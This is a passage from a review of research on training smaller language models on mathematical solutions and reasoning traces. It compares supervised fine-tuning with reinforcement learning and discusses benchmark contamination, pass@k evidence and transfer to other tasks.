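| MATH part of MetaMathQA | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| Human solutions to GSM8K | 41.6% | 3.0% |
| GSM8K part of MetaMathQA | 64.4% | 5.7% |

Training on the MATH part of MetaMathQA, which contains no GSM8K problems, raised the GSM8K score by 20 points. Training on the GSM8K part raised it by 50, so competition problems alone produced about two fifths of that gain. Training on human solutions to the same MATH problems did not raise the score. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. GSM8K data raised the MATH score by 3 points, compared with 15 for MATH data.

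Adding backward questions to the rest of the MATH data also raised the GSM8K score, from 29.1% to 34.6%, although it made the training set larger.

### Training on theorems instead of solutions

Peng, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) argue in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* that training on problems and solutions teaches students to link certain words to certain methods, but not when a method applies. They asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle and varied one of its angles. The theorem applies only at 90 degrees, but the models often favoured "yes" at other angles, especially when the question contained the words "right angle". The models also attached correct facts to the wrong objects. For example, a tangent to a circle meets the radius at a right angle, but a model might assign that right angle to a different pair of lines. Fine-tuning on ordinary solutions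 made this error more common.

Their remedy was to train on the rules themselves. A language model extracted about 6,400 theorems and techniques from the MATH training set. For each, it wrote a definition, the conditions under which it holds, an explanation, two examples and a counterexample that breaks one of the conditions. Other training items combine several theorems into a chain. These are the results on MATH500 and GSM1k, next to ordinary SFT on MATH problems and solutions:

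| Student and test | Before training | Ordinary SFT | Theorem data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM1k | 56.3% | 39.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM1k | 73.9% | 64.2% | 76.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH500 | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM1k | 39.9% | 26.7% | 41.4% |

Mistral is the clearest case of a misleading benchmark gain. Ordinary SFT raised its MATH500 score by almost four points but lowered its GSM1k score by thirteen. Training on the theorem data avoided that loss, but the GSM1k gains were only one or two points, about what chance could produce.

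These results do not show that SFT on a stronger model's solutions has the same effect. The ordinary SFT data appears to be MATH's own short, human-written solutions, so the comparison between theorems and solutions is also one between machine-written and human-written text. That difference mattered in the experiment by Ren, Wu and Liu, where training Mistral on human solutions to MATH algebra problems lowered its GSM8K score, while training it on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it. A third group of students, trained on a strong model's solutions to the same problems, would have separated the effect of using theorems from the effect of using machine-written text.

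The starting scores are also puzzling. Llama-3.1-8B scores 40.4% here before training, but Toshniwal and colleagues reported 51.9% for Meta's instruction-trained version on the full MATH test. Mistral's 40.6% is well above the 28.2% that Liu and colleagues measured on MATH after training Mistral-7B on all of MetaMathQA. Differences in prompts or grading may contribute, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

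Nor is the theorem data always correct. One of the printed examples places point D on side BC of a triangle and says that the line BD bisects the angle at B. This is impossible, because BD then runs along the side itself. The improved students also still make unsupported jumps. In one showcase answer, the student has to solve

(x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³

The model expands the right-hand side with 400x instead of 600x. It carries the mistake through the next four lines, but later writes down the correct factors, which do not follow from its equation. Its final answer of 3, 5 and 7 is right, but these are also the values that make each bracket zero, so it could have guessed them from the problem.

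### Contests held after training

New contests provide problems that students trained on long traces are unlikely to have seen, as GSM1k did for earlier students. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, tests models on competitions soon after they take place, before the problems have had much time to enter training data.

Student models from 2025 and 2026 generally scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. LIMO lost more than 12 points and OpenThinker3-7B almost 16, while AM-Thinking-v1, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B and DASD-4B-Thinking lost between 5 and 11. Contamination with the 2024 problems could explain the drop, but so could a harder contest in 2025. With 30 problems each year, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 13 points. The drop across all five students adds little evidence, because they were all tested on the same two contests.

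LIMO gives the best estimate of how much of a gain holds on unseen problems. Its base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, came out in September 2024, so its pre-training data could not have included the 2025 problems. LIMO's training raised the model's AIME 2024 score by 41 points, from 16.5%. If the base model would also have scored about 16.5% on AIME 2025, LIMO's 44.6% on that contest is a gain of 28 points, or roughly 70% of the 2024 gain. If the 2025 contest was harder, the base model would probably have scored lower, and that percentage would be higher.

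DASD-4B-Thinking gained 36 points on AIME 2025. But the model it started from came out in August 2025, months after the contest, and may have been trained on those problems, so the gain still needs to be tested on newer ones.

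## Does the student learn to reason or copy the form of reasoning?

Student models both learn to reason and copy the form of reasoning, in proportions that depend on the base model and the data. Ten worked examples raised one strong base model's average score from 38% to 64%, and ten garbled ones raised it to 52%. So few examples can hardly have taught it any mathematics. Large sets of long reasoning traces seem to teach more, since students trained on them can apparently solve a wider range of problems than their base models, even when both get many attempts.

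### What each explanation predicts

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it a format, by making it use abilities it already had more reliably, or by giving it new abilities. If format is the main cause, a handful of examples should produce most of the gain, and the mathematics in them should hardly matter. If the base model already had the ability, it should solve the same problems as the fine-tuned model when given many attempts, so fine-tuning should raise pass@1 but leave pass@k about the same for large k. New abilities should raise pass@k at large k too.

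Pass@1 alone can't show whether training taught a model to solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and never solves another, so its pass@1 is 10%. After training, it might solve the first problem 90% of the time and still never solve the second, or it might solve the first 70% of the time and the second 20%. Its pass@1 is 45% in both cases. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model solves only the first problem in the first case and almost certainly solves both in the second.

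### Copying a chatbot's style

The best-known argument that students merely imitate comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), a study of general chat. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues gathered ChatGPT output that was already public: about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from an existing dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on different amounts of it. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

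On benchmarks of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, however, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Using a larger base model improved their scores, but training on more ChatGPT data did not.

One of the printed examples shows how the raters could have missed this. Asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the student both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the student's list is wrong throughout. Both answers sound confident and are well organized, so a rater who doesn't know the subject might not notice the errors.

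This result does not carry over directly to mathematics, where the grader checks the final answer and a fluent wrong solution gets no credit. The training data is also much narrower, since a student tested on GSM8K trains on very similar problems. Gudibande and colleagues also tried narrow training, using 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The student improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy, so they concluded that copying one specific ability is far more feasible than copying all of them.

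Even that gain may come partly from the student learning to give short answers in the expected form, using facts already in its base model. The test counts only answers that exactly match the listed one, and 6,000 examples can't have covered most of the facts in the test.

### Ten examples are enough for some base models

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, took the format explanation to its extreme and fine-tuned a model on ten solutions. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, and the teacher was the instruction-trained version of the same model. For each test, they picked ten similar problems and repeated the solutions 20 times in training. They also damaged the solutions in several ways:

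| Ten training examples | Average of five tests | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 54.2% | 59.4% |
| Correct solutions | 64.0% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% | 79.2% | 88.2% |
| Steps in disrupted order | 52.4% | 69.8% | 83.6% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| Reasoning that does not match the answer | 46.7% | 48.4% | 67.6% |
| Answers without any working | 8.3% | 16.8% | 2.6% |

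The choice of examples made little difference. Across five random sets of ten, the MATH500 score averaged 81.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from format, by which they mean the whole habit of solving a problem step by step, which is much more than putting the answer in a box. A model that writes out its steps still has to get them right, and ten garbled examples can't have taught it how. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the gain didn't come from new abilities, but the model's existing ability explains the gain at least as well as format does. The content also mattered somewhat, since disrupting the order of the steps lowered scores by almost 12 points on average.

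The starting score is also unreliable. The paper gives the untrained model's score on a test of college mathematics as 21.6% in one table and 37.5% in another. Putting two worked examples in the untrained model's prompt raised its score on olympiad problems from 16.6% to 29.8% but lowered it on GSM8K from 57.7% to 28.1%. A base model's score evidently depends heavily on how the question is put, so training could raise it substantially without teaching the model any mathematics.

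When Yang and colleagues increased the training set from ten examples per source to as many as 2,500, the student's average over four tests did not rise above the 65.3% it had reached with ten per source. The format explanation predicts this, but the teacher's own limits may be the reason. The teacher scores 83.2% on MATH500, and ten examples per source had already brought the student to 81.2%, so the student had little left to learn from it.

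The result also does not hold for every base model. DeepSeek-Math-7B averaged 9.9% over six tests before training on ten examples and 10.2% after. Yang and colleagues think that weak models can't pick up the format from so few examples. But four of its six scores changed by less than a tenth of a point, so the training may have barely changed the model. The model can improve a lot with more data, since it scored 39.9% on MATH after training on 60,000 of Zeng and colleagues' items, compared with 12.4% on MATH500 in this experiment.

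### The order of the steps

Long traces allow a finer test because researchers can disrupt their structure while leaving the individual steps intact. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Before training, their student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, averaged 54.2% over four mathematics tests (calculated from the four reported scores; the paper prints 56.7%). Training on the unaltered traces raised the average to 66.3%.

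The first experiments damaged the content of the training traces. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers gave 63.1% accuracy. Deleting every sentence with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think again" gave 63.0%. Replacing half of all digits with random ones gave 64.2%, and replacing 70% gave 62.0%, even though the traces then contained statements like "1 + 1 = 3".

Then they damaged the structure. They had a language model split each trace into steps and altered a third, two thirds or all of them:

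| Change to the steps | A third | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Shuffling all the steps removed most of the gain, and deleting or replacing all of them left the student worse than before training. The replacement steps were sensible and came from correct traces for other problems, so a step about counting could appear in a geometry solution.

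Students most clearly copy form when they are trained on traces with damaged structure. After training on fully shuffled traces, over 92% of the student's answers began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. With two thirds of the steps deleted, the student used 45 times as many of these words as before training, but its accuracy did not rise. Students trained on traces with replaced steps announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". So a student can pick up the vocabulary of checking without doing any checking. Removing words like "Wait" from the training data lowered accuracy by only three points, so a student can also learn to check without them.

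Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. The second half of that is too strong, because replacing all the digits lowered the average score to 2.7%. The difference between 70% and 100% has a simple explanation. When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

because a random replacement is correct a tenth of the time. Each wrong digit appears with probability 0.07. Across thousands of traces, the right digit is still by far the most common one in its place, and a student that favours the most probable digit will usually write it. When all the digits are random, each of the ten is equally likely and the student has nothing to learn from. The errors cancel out, much as isolated wrong labels did in Wilson and Huang's reinforcement learning experiments. Shuffled steps don't cancel out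 in this way, since hardly any of the shuffled traces show a correct order that the student could pick out.

The results for deleted steps are also harder to interpret because deletion shortens the solutions. When all the steps are deleted, only the written-up solution at the end remains, so the student also learns to write much shorter answers. Shuffling and replacement avoid this problem, and both still did much more harm than wrong digits.

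Another result in the same paper suggests that the student gained little new knowledge. Li, Cao and colleagues repeated the training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Earlier research had found that LoRA works poorly when a model has to learn many facts. Here it did about as well as full training, and with 17,000 traces from QwQ, both scored 33.3% on AIME 2024.

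### Learning to turn back

A short solution contains no dead ends, so a student trained only on short solutions never sees how to back out of one. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) proved that this can make an enormous difference in a toy problem. Their model is a table of probabilities for moving around a graph, which is far simpler than a language model.

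The graph starts at a point that leads to a fork with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch is a chain of K pairs of points, and L parallel edges join the two points of each pair. The model can't identify the right branch, so it has to try one, return to the fork if it was wrong, and try again.

SFT on shortest paths teaches the model to go forward, because all the examples go forward. Training never touches the probabilities for moving backward, so they keep the values from before. On its way back, the model has to make two choices at each pair. It continues back across the pair with probability L/(L + 1), and then leaves the pair behind with probability 1/(L + 1). If it turns around at any point, it runs all the way to the dead end again. The chance of getting out in one try is therefore

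(L / (L + 1)²)^K

With five parallel edges and three pairs, this probability is (5/36)³, or 0.27%, so the model needs about 373 tries on average to leave a single wrong branch. Each additional pair multiplies that number by about seven.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for long paths solves the problem. The model trains on its own failed attempts and learns that the shortest way out of a dead end is to go straight back. In an experiment with 15 branches of 15 pairs, the average search fell to 900 moves.

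The limit comes from training on the shortest paths, not from SFT itself. Wei and Kim also prove that a new model learns to backtrack efficiently when SFT uses the complete paths of the model trained by reinforcement learning, including the wrong branches. GPT-4's short solutions resemble the shortest paths, while R1's traces resemble the complete ones.

Real student models probably depend less on the fine-tuning data to learn to change course, because their pre-training text already includes examples of people changing their minds. Evidence is mixed on whether wrong turns in the fine-tuning data help. Luo, Mao and colleagues' students generally did better when trained on R1's traces without failed steps. But Yu, Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by another team, Luo, Song and colleagues, as evidence that keeping wrong steps may help students learn to check their work and backtrack.

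### Right at least once in 256 attempts

The strongest claim that student models already have mathematical ability comes from the Xwin-Math experiments of Li, Wang and colleagues, who had a LLaMA-2-7B student answer every test problem 256 times. It got at least one right answer on 97.7% of GSM8K problems and 72.0% of a 500-problem sample of MATH, although single attempts succeeded only about 48% and 8% of the time, respectively. They concluded that the model already had strong mathematical ability and was merely inconsistent.

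The model had already been fine-tuned on 7,500 examples for each test. GPT-4 Turbo apparently wrote them, since the model's single-attempt scores match those of the students trained on that data. Li, Wang and colleagues assumed, citing earlier research, that such training adds no ability. Whether it does is the question here, so the result shows what a lightly trained student can do but doesn't show how much of that came from pre-training.

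They also found that single-attempt accuracy rose steeply as they increased the training data to hundreds of thousands of examples, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts stayed roughly flat. That share had almost no room to rise on GSM8K, but it could have risen by 28 points on MATH. The extra data therefore seems to have helped the student solve few problems that it couldn't already solve occasionally.

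Luck could account for much of the high figures, however. If a student has a 2% chance of stumbling on the right answer in each attempt, it will do so at least once in 256 attempts with probability

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ = 99.4%

With a 0.5% chance of a correct answer per attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer over repeated attempts reaches 72%, the same as the MATH result. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, and a student that combines the numbers in a grade-school problem more or less at random will sometimes get the right total. Someone has to read the solutions to rule out such lucky answers.

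Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read some of the solutions for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They chose the GSM8K problems that a base model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck should matter most. For 24 of these 25 problems, the model had written at least one solution with correct reasoning. The same was true of five out of six AIME 2024 problems, excluding a seventh where the reasoning skipped too many steps to judge. So for these models, most of the rare successes were not luck. But the models were newer than LLaMA-2 and probably stronger, and the study did not check MATH, so LLaMA-2's 72% on MATH remains uncertain.

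Li, Cao and colleagues trained student models on 17,000 long traces and compared them with the same models before training. On olympiad problems, the trained models scored about as well in one attempt as the untrained models did in 2 to 16 attempts, when a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Models that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from training. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved less than 10% of the problems in eight attempts and barely improved when trained. The untrained models' scores were still rising after 128 attempts, so training had not yet brought out everything they could do.

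### Does distillation widen the range of solvable problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reinforcement learning with checked answers gives a model new abilities. They compared base models with versions trained this way, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, for k up to the hundreds. The trained versions solved more problems at small k, but the base models solved more at large k on every test. On Minerva, a set of harder quantitative problems, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Reinforcement learning had made good solutions more likely, but the trained models no longer found some rare ones.

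Yue, Chen and colleagues found that distilled students often solved a wider range of problems than their base models, and concluded that a student can learn new patterns of reasoning from its teacher.

The difference makes sense given how the two methods work. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reward on a problem where every sampled attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and gets 16 attempts in training, it has about a 1.6% chance of producing a solution that training could reinforce. In distillation, the teacher supplies the solution, so the student can learn from problems it would never have solved. The limit on reinforcement learning may not be permanent, since the same paper argues that ordering the training problems in a curriculum can overcome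 it.

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) compared solutions from base models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the students DeepSeek trained from them on R1's traces, and versions trained by reinforcement learning. Each model made 256 attempts at each problem, drawn from AIME and AMC, and the team counted groups of solutions with similar text. DeepSeek's students had more groups of correct solutions than their base models and kept many of the groups of incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of groups of both kinds and drastically reduced incorrect solutions.

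A student's solutions can fall into more groups without using more methods. The similarity measure compares short sequences of characters, so it can separate two long traces that use the same method in different words, and R1's students write very long traces. Higher accuracy may also increase the number of groups because there are more correct solutions to sort. But that can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning also raises accuracy but reduces the number of groups.

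A second analysis in the same paper depends less on the wording of whole solutions. Matsutani and colleagues sorted sentences into 2,000 groups by meaning and traced each solution as a path through the groups. Reinforcement learning concentrated the paths in a small number of heavily used groups, while training on R1's traces spread them over many more and added connections between groups that were absent from the base model's solutions.

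If distillation adds anything, it may be knowledge rather than a better way of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares a base model with DeepSeek's student and a second student. The second was trained only on R1-style responses to questions the base model could already answer in some attempts, so it saw the teacher's style of reasoning but little new knowledge. The paper concludes that distillation widens the range of solvable problems through new knowledge rather than new reasoning patterns.

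In mathematics, it is hard to separate knowledge from ways of reasoning. A student that learns to solve a counting problem by subtracting the unwanted cases from the total has gained both. DeepSeek's student also trained on about 800,000 samples, including problems too hard for the base model, so the two students' data differed in amount and difficulty as well as novelty.

### Combining learned skills

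Solving a problem that needs a new combination of skills would be good evidence of reasoning, because the student can't have copied the whole solution. With 100 skills there are 4,950 possible pairs, so a training set is unlikely to contain a good example of every pair, let alone every group of three.

Yu, Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yao and colleagues as evidence that student models can genuinely reason. In that research, models trained on step-by-step solutions solved unseen or more complex problems by combining simple skills they had learned.

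But students are worse at combining skills than at using them separately. When Hosseini and colleagues joined GSM8K problems in pairs, models solved fewer pairs than their accuracy on single problems predicted, and long fine-tuning on single problems widened the gap. To learn to combine skills, students may need training solutions that show the steps of longer problems.

### Effort compared with people's

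People take longer to solve harder problems, and reasoning models write longer traces for them. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to test whether student models learn which problems need more reasoning or only learn to write long traces. The first phrase in the title comes from a Chinese story about a man who tries to copy the way people in Handan walk, fails, and forgets how to walk.

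Researchers gave 14 models arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems for which human response times were already available. For each model, they measured the correlation between the logarithms of its reasoning length and people's response times. The correlation was 0.64 for R1 and averaged 0.34 for the six students that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. Instruction-trained versions of the students' base models averaged 0.53.

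Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the length of R1's reasoning without learning how R1 adjusts that length to the problem. Their fitted line suggests that each student writes about 2.44 times as much per correct answer as its counterpart, regardless of the problem's difficulty.

Those two claims are inconsistent. If a student made every answer 2.44 times as long, the logarithm of each length would rise by the same amount, and the correlation with people's times would not change. The correlation fell, so the students must have lengthened some answers much more than others, and the factor of 2.44 can only be an average.

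Matsutani and colleagues list the three smaller Qwen students as starting from base models without instruction training, so comparing them with instruction-trained models also doesn't show how fine-tuning changed them. Instruction training may itself have taught the comparison models to adjust the length of their answers to the question.

The students were still more accurate than the instruction-trained models, averaging 90.0% compared with 85.7% overall and 96.4% compared with 83.9% on syllogisms. A student can evidently get more answers right even when it doesn't allocate effort the way people do.

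When problems vary more in difficulty, students do write longer answers to the harder ones. After training on long traces, the student of Li, Cao and colleagues averaged 3,972 tokens on MATH500 and 15,902 on AIME 2024, about four times as many. Before training, it averaged 684 and 825. Hu and colleagues used mostly problems that were easy for the larger students, and this range may be too narrow to show the effect.

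### How all of this can be true at once

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different stages of the same improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 54.2% on MATH500 as a base model and 81.2% after ten examples. DeepSeek's 7B student, trained from the same base model on about 800,000 samples, scored 92.8%. If the two teams' grading was comparable, ten examples were enough for about 70% of the total gain. Researchers who study this first part of the gain will mostly find that the student learned a format and used abilities it already had. Any new ability is more likely to be found in the rest of the gain.

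The proportions also depend on the test, since learning to write out the steps helps most when the model can already carry them out. On Omni-MATH, a harder set of olympiad problems, the same ten examples raised the score only from 18.3% to 23.6%.

Li, Wang and colleagues did not see the range of problems a student could solve widen after training, while Yue, Chen and colleagues did. The type of solution probably explains the difference. The first group used short solutions from GPT-4 Turbo, and the second studied students of reasoning models, whose traces show how to get out of a dead end. But the base models and tests also differed, and neither group compared pass@k for the same base model trained on each kind of solution.

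Copying the form of reasoning also overlaps with reasoning itself, because a language model does its working in the text it writes. To find what James pays for his beef, a student can write 5 × 4 = 20 and then use the 20 to write 20 × 5.50 = 110. A student that answers at once has to produce 110 without that written step. If a student copies the habit of writing the intermediate line, it also does the intermediate calculation, provided that it can multiply. Similarly, a student that writes "Wait" out of habit and then recalculates the last line may find a real mistake, but one that learned the word from shuffled traces has no coherent step to recheck.

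## Does the training carry over beyond mathematics, and does reinforcement learning do better?

Training on mathematics solutions can also improve a student model's scores in science and programming, but the result depends on the solutions, the length of training and the base model. One strong base model gained 19 points on graduate-level science questions after eight passes over long reasoning traces, but lost almost six after training on short human solutions to the same problems. Reinforcement learning usually harms a model's other abilities less, although part of its reported advantage probably comes from students giving answers in a format the grader could not parse.

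### How reinforcement learning with checked answers works

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, a model writes its own solutions and a program rewards the ones whose final answer is right. A widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, its advantage is

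Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting the size of each update. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method needs an answer key, but it doesn't need solutions written by a stronger model.

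### The claim that SFT memorizes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can cope when the rules of a task change. In its card game, the model has to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 on the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, for example, 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 24 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different equation, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4 = 24.

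"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" compared reinforcement learning with further supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using equal compute, on an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had already had some SFT. In a card game where the goal is to make 24 from four cards, the model trained with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10, then was tested with them counting as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while more SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with more SFT, which suggests that the SFT model kept giving compass directions.

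The card game is weaker evidence for the benefit of reinforcement learning than for the harm done by SFT. The gain was only 3.5 points, and it depended on a checking program that responded to each attempt and let the model try again. With ten rounds of checking, reinforcement learning added about six points under the new rule, but with one round it added only half a point. Both tasks are also much narrower than a mathematics dataset, which contains thousands of different problems.

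### Mathematics training and other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made a comparison closer to ordinary practice. They trained the base model of Qwen3-14B on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One student had SFT on correct long traces from Qwen3-32B, and the other had reinforcement learning on the same problems. These are average scores on three groups of four tests:

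| Tests | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science and code | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The 51.0% is the average of the four published scores; the paper prints 60.0%.)

SFT on mathematics helped with some other subjects. The student's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, rose from 42.6% to 55.9%, within two points of the other student's. Most of the harm was in the last group, where the average fell by more than half.

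Lost knowledge can't explain all of that harm. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains made-up information, the SFT student's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. The answers are yes or no, so random guessing would score about 50%. The student must usually have failed to give an answer that the grader could use. Its fall from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, may be more serious. When the prompt asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, the student produced a long deliberation that repeatedly used "Wait" and "Hmm".

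Huan and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training moved the model's token probabilities from those of the base model. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after SFT on the teacher's answers without long reasoning. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it does little to change how the model writes emails, while SFT also teaches it habits from the teacher's text that have nothing to do with the answer.

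Before running this experiment, they had compared more than 20 public models, using what they call a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

Models trained by reinforcement learning scored consistently higher on the transfer index, which divides the relative gain on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics. But the individual test scores are a better guide, because a small gain in mathematics or a low starting score on another test can inflate the index. The student trained without long reasoning improved little in mathematics and rose from 10.7% to 69.3% on one planning test, so its index for other reasoning tests was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the student trained by reinforcement learning.

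### What happens with longer training and better data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer when they trained the same base model for one pass, but got much better results with eight. Their main dataset had 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one correct long trace from Qwen3-32B.

They also made three comparison sets of about the same size. The first kept only the teacher's final write-up of each solution, without the reasoning before it. The second had NuminaMath's human-written solutions to the same problems. The third had long traces for Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 36 from 3, 5 and 7 with (5 + 7) × 3. These traces are full of trial, error and checking, but contain no mathematics beyond arithmetic.

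| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Long traces | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same, reasoning removed | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown traces | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

Training on the long traces improved scores on every test, including the two unrelated to mathematics. Most of the gain disappeared when Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning but kept the same problems and final solutions. Learning how to present an answer therefore explains little of the improvement on AIME or GPQA. It may be enough to explain the improvement on IFEval, where the student trained without long reasoning did best.

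Training on NuminaMath's solutions lowered all four scores, while training on the teacher's short write-ups raised them. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier studies of SFT often used NuminaMath. Such studies would have made SFT look worse than it has to, because they trained models on terse solutions that often skip steps.

The most surprising result is that a student trained only on Countdown, an arithmetic game, gained 27 points on a mathematics contest and about nine on science questions. Chu and colleagues had used a very similar card game, and their SFT student could not handle a new value for the king. Ren and colleagues note that the earlier experiment did not use long reasoning traces. This may explain much of the difference, but the base models also differed.

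The student probably learned from Countdown to try several approaches and check them, since it couldn't have learned geometry or chemistry from the game. This helps only if the student already knows the subject. The results for InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker base model despite its size, support this explanation. Countdown traces raised its MATH500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%, while long mathematics traces raised it to 80.3%.

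### The dip and the recovery

Scores outside mathematics fell sharply at the start of training and then recovered. Ren and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three random seeds and got these averages:

| Training so far | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 41.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| A quarter of a pass | 24.3% | 29.3% | 15.5% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
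| One pass | 48.3% | 46.1% | 42.0% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| Four passes | 61.3% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| Eight passes | 66.0% | 63.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

(The base model's GPQA score is 44.1% in the paper's main comparison and 41.8% here.)

After a quarter of a pass through the training data, the student's responses to IFEval prompts averaged 28,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, and many must therefore have ended without a usable answer. Later the responses became shorter and the scores rose. In one geometry problem, the half-trained student repeatedly wrote that its equation was too hard but continued with it until it ran out of tokens. The fully trained student made an arithmetic mistake, solved the problem a second way, got a different result and then found the error.

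After one pass, the training appeared to have improved mathematics and harmed instruction following. That is close to what Huan and colleagues reported, and Ren and colleagues think short training explains the earlier result. Their explanation fits this base model well, but not every model they tested. After eight passes, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B had gained 18 points on AIME and 19 on GPQA, but its IFEval score was still 13 points below where it started.

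Repetition helped more than variety when the number of training steps was fixed. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME and 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass over all 20,480 gave 48.0% and 46.8%. In Orca-Math, by contrast, nearly all the benefit of SFT came in the first pass, presumably because short solutions to grade-school problems are easier to learn from than long traces. But with 16 passes and a constant high learning rate, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

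### Why weaker students gain less

The same 20,480 traces helped smaller models in the Qwen3 family much less. The 8-billion-parameter student rose from 12.0% to 47.7% on AIME and from 39.7% to 48.5% on GPQA, but gained only two points in programming. The 1.7-billion-parameter student fell slightly on AIME, from 5.7% to 5.0%, and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA, but it improved from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

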